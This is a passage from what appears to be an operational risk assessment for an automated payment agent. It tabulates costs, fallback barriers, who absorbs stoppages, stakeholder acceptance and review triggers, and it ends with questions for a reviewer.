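| Reason for stopping | The check saves us $200,000 a year, which is less than it costs. It saves us and our merchants $680,000 together, which is more. We expect harm further on to strengthen the case for the check. |
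| Barriers and who runs them | Script that undoes changes: platform team, tested October 14 with the configuration system switched off. Alarm on completed payments: operations, tested weekly. Engineer on call: operations, never tested at night. Second card readers: merchants; 9 of the 40 we phoned have one. |
| Omitted share | About 30%, but possibly anything from 8% to 64%. About 80% if the same fault disables merchants' second card readers. |
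| Who takes over | Public services: the city treasurer, who will open a cash desk. Merchants: their own cash flow, for stoppages of up to two days. Suppliers: nobody. |
| Proof of acceptance | City treasurer: signed letter, November 12. Merchants: 6,100 of 10,000 have agreed to the notice; we are phoning the rest, largest first. Suppliers: none. |
| What reopens the question | The agent gets a new permission. The model's answers change in the nightly test. A barrier fails a test. We pass 12,000 merchants or add a public service. Anyone reports an effect not listed here. Otherwise, December 1, 2027. |
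| Owner | Head of operations |

The entry for suppliers is uncomfortable to read, but it should stay because it lets the head of operations see that nobody has agreed to look after those suppliers.

A reviewer who has an hour with this page could ask:

1. Is anyone using the assessment for a decision other than the one it names?
2. Could a merchant read it and know what to prepare for?
3. Is the reason for stopping true in this case, and what evidence would show that it isn't?
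4. Could the check itself do harm beyond the boundary, for instance by delaying an urgent repair?
5. Which barriers could the failure disable, and has anyone tested them in that condition?
6. Which guess has the most influence on the omitted share, and who could improve it in a day?
7. If you phone the city treasurer's office, can the person who answers explain what the office accepted?
8. If a supplier went bankrupt after a stoppage, how would the company find out?
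9. Has any of the events that reopen the question already happened?
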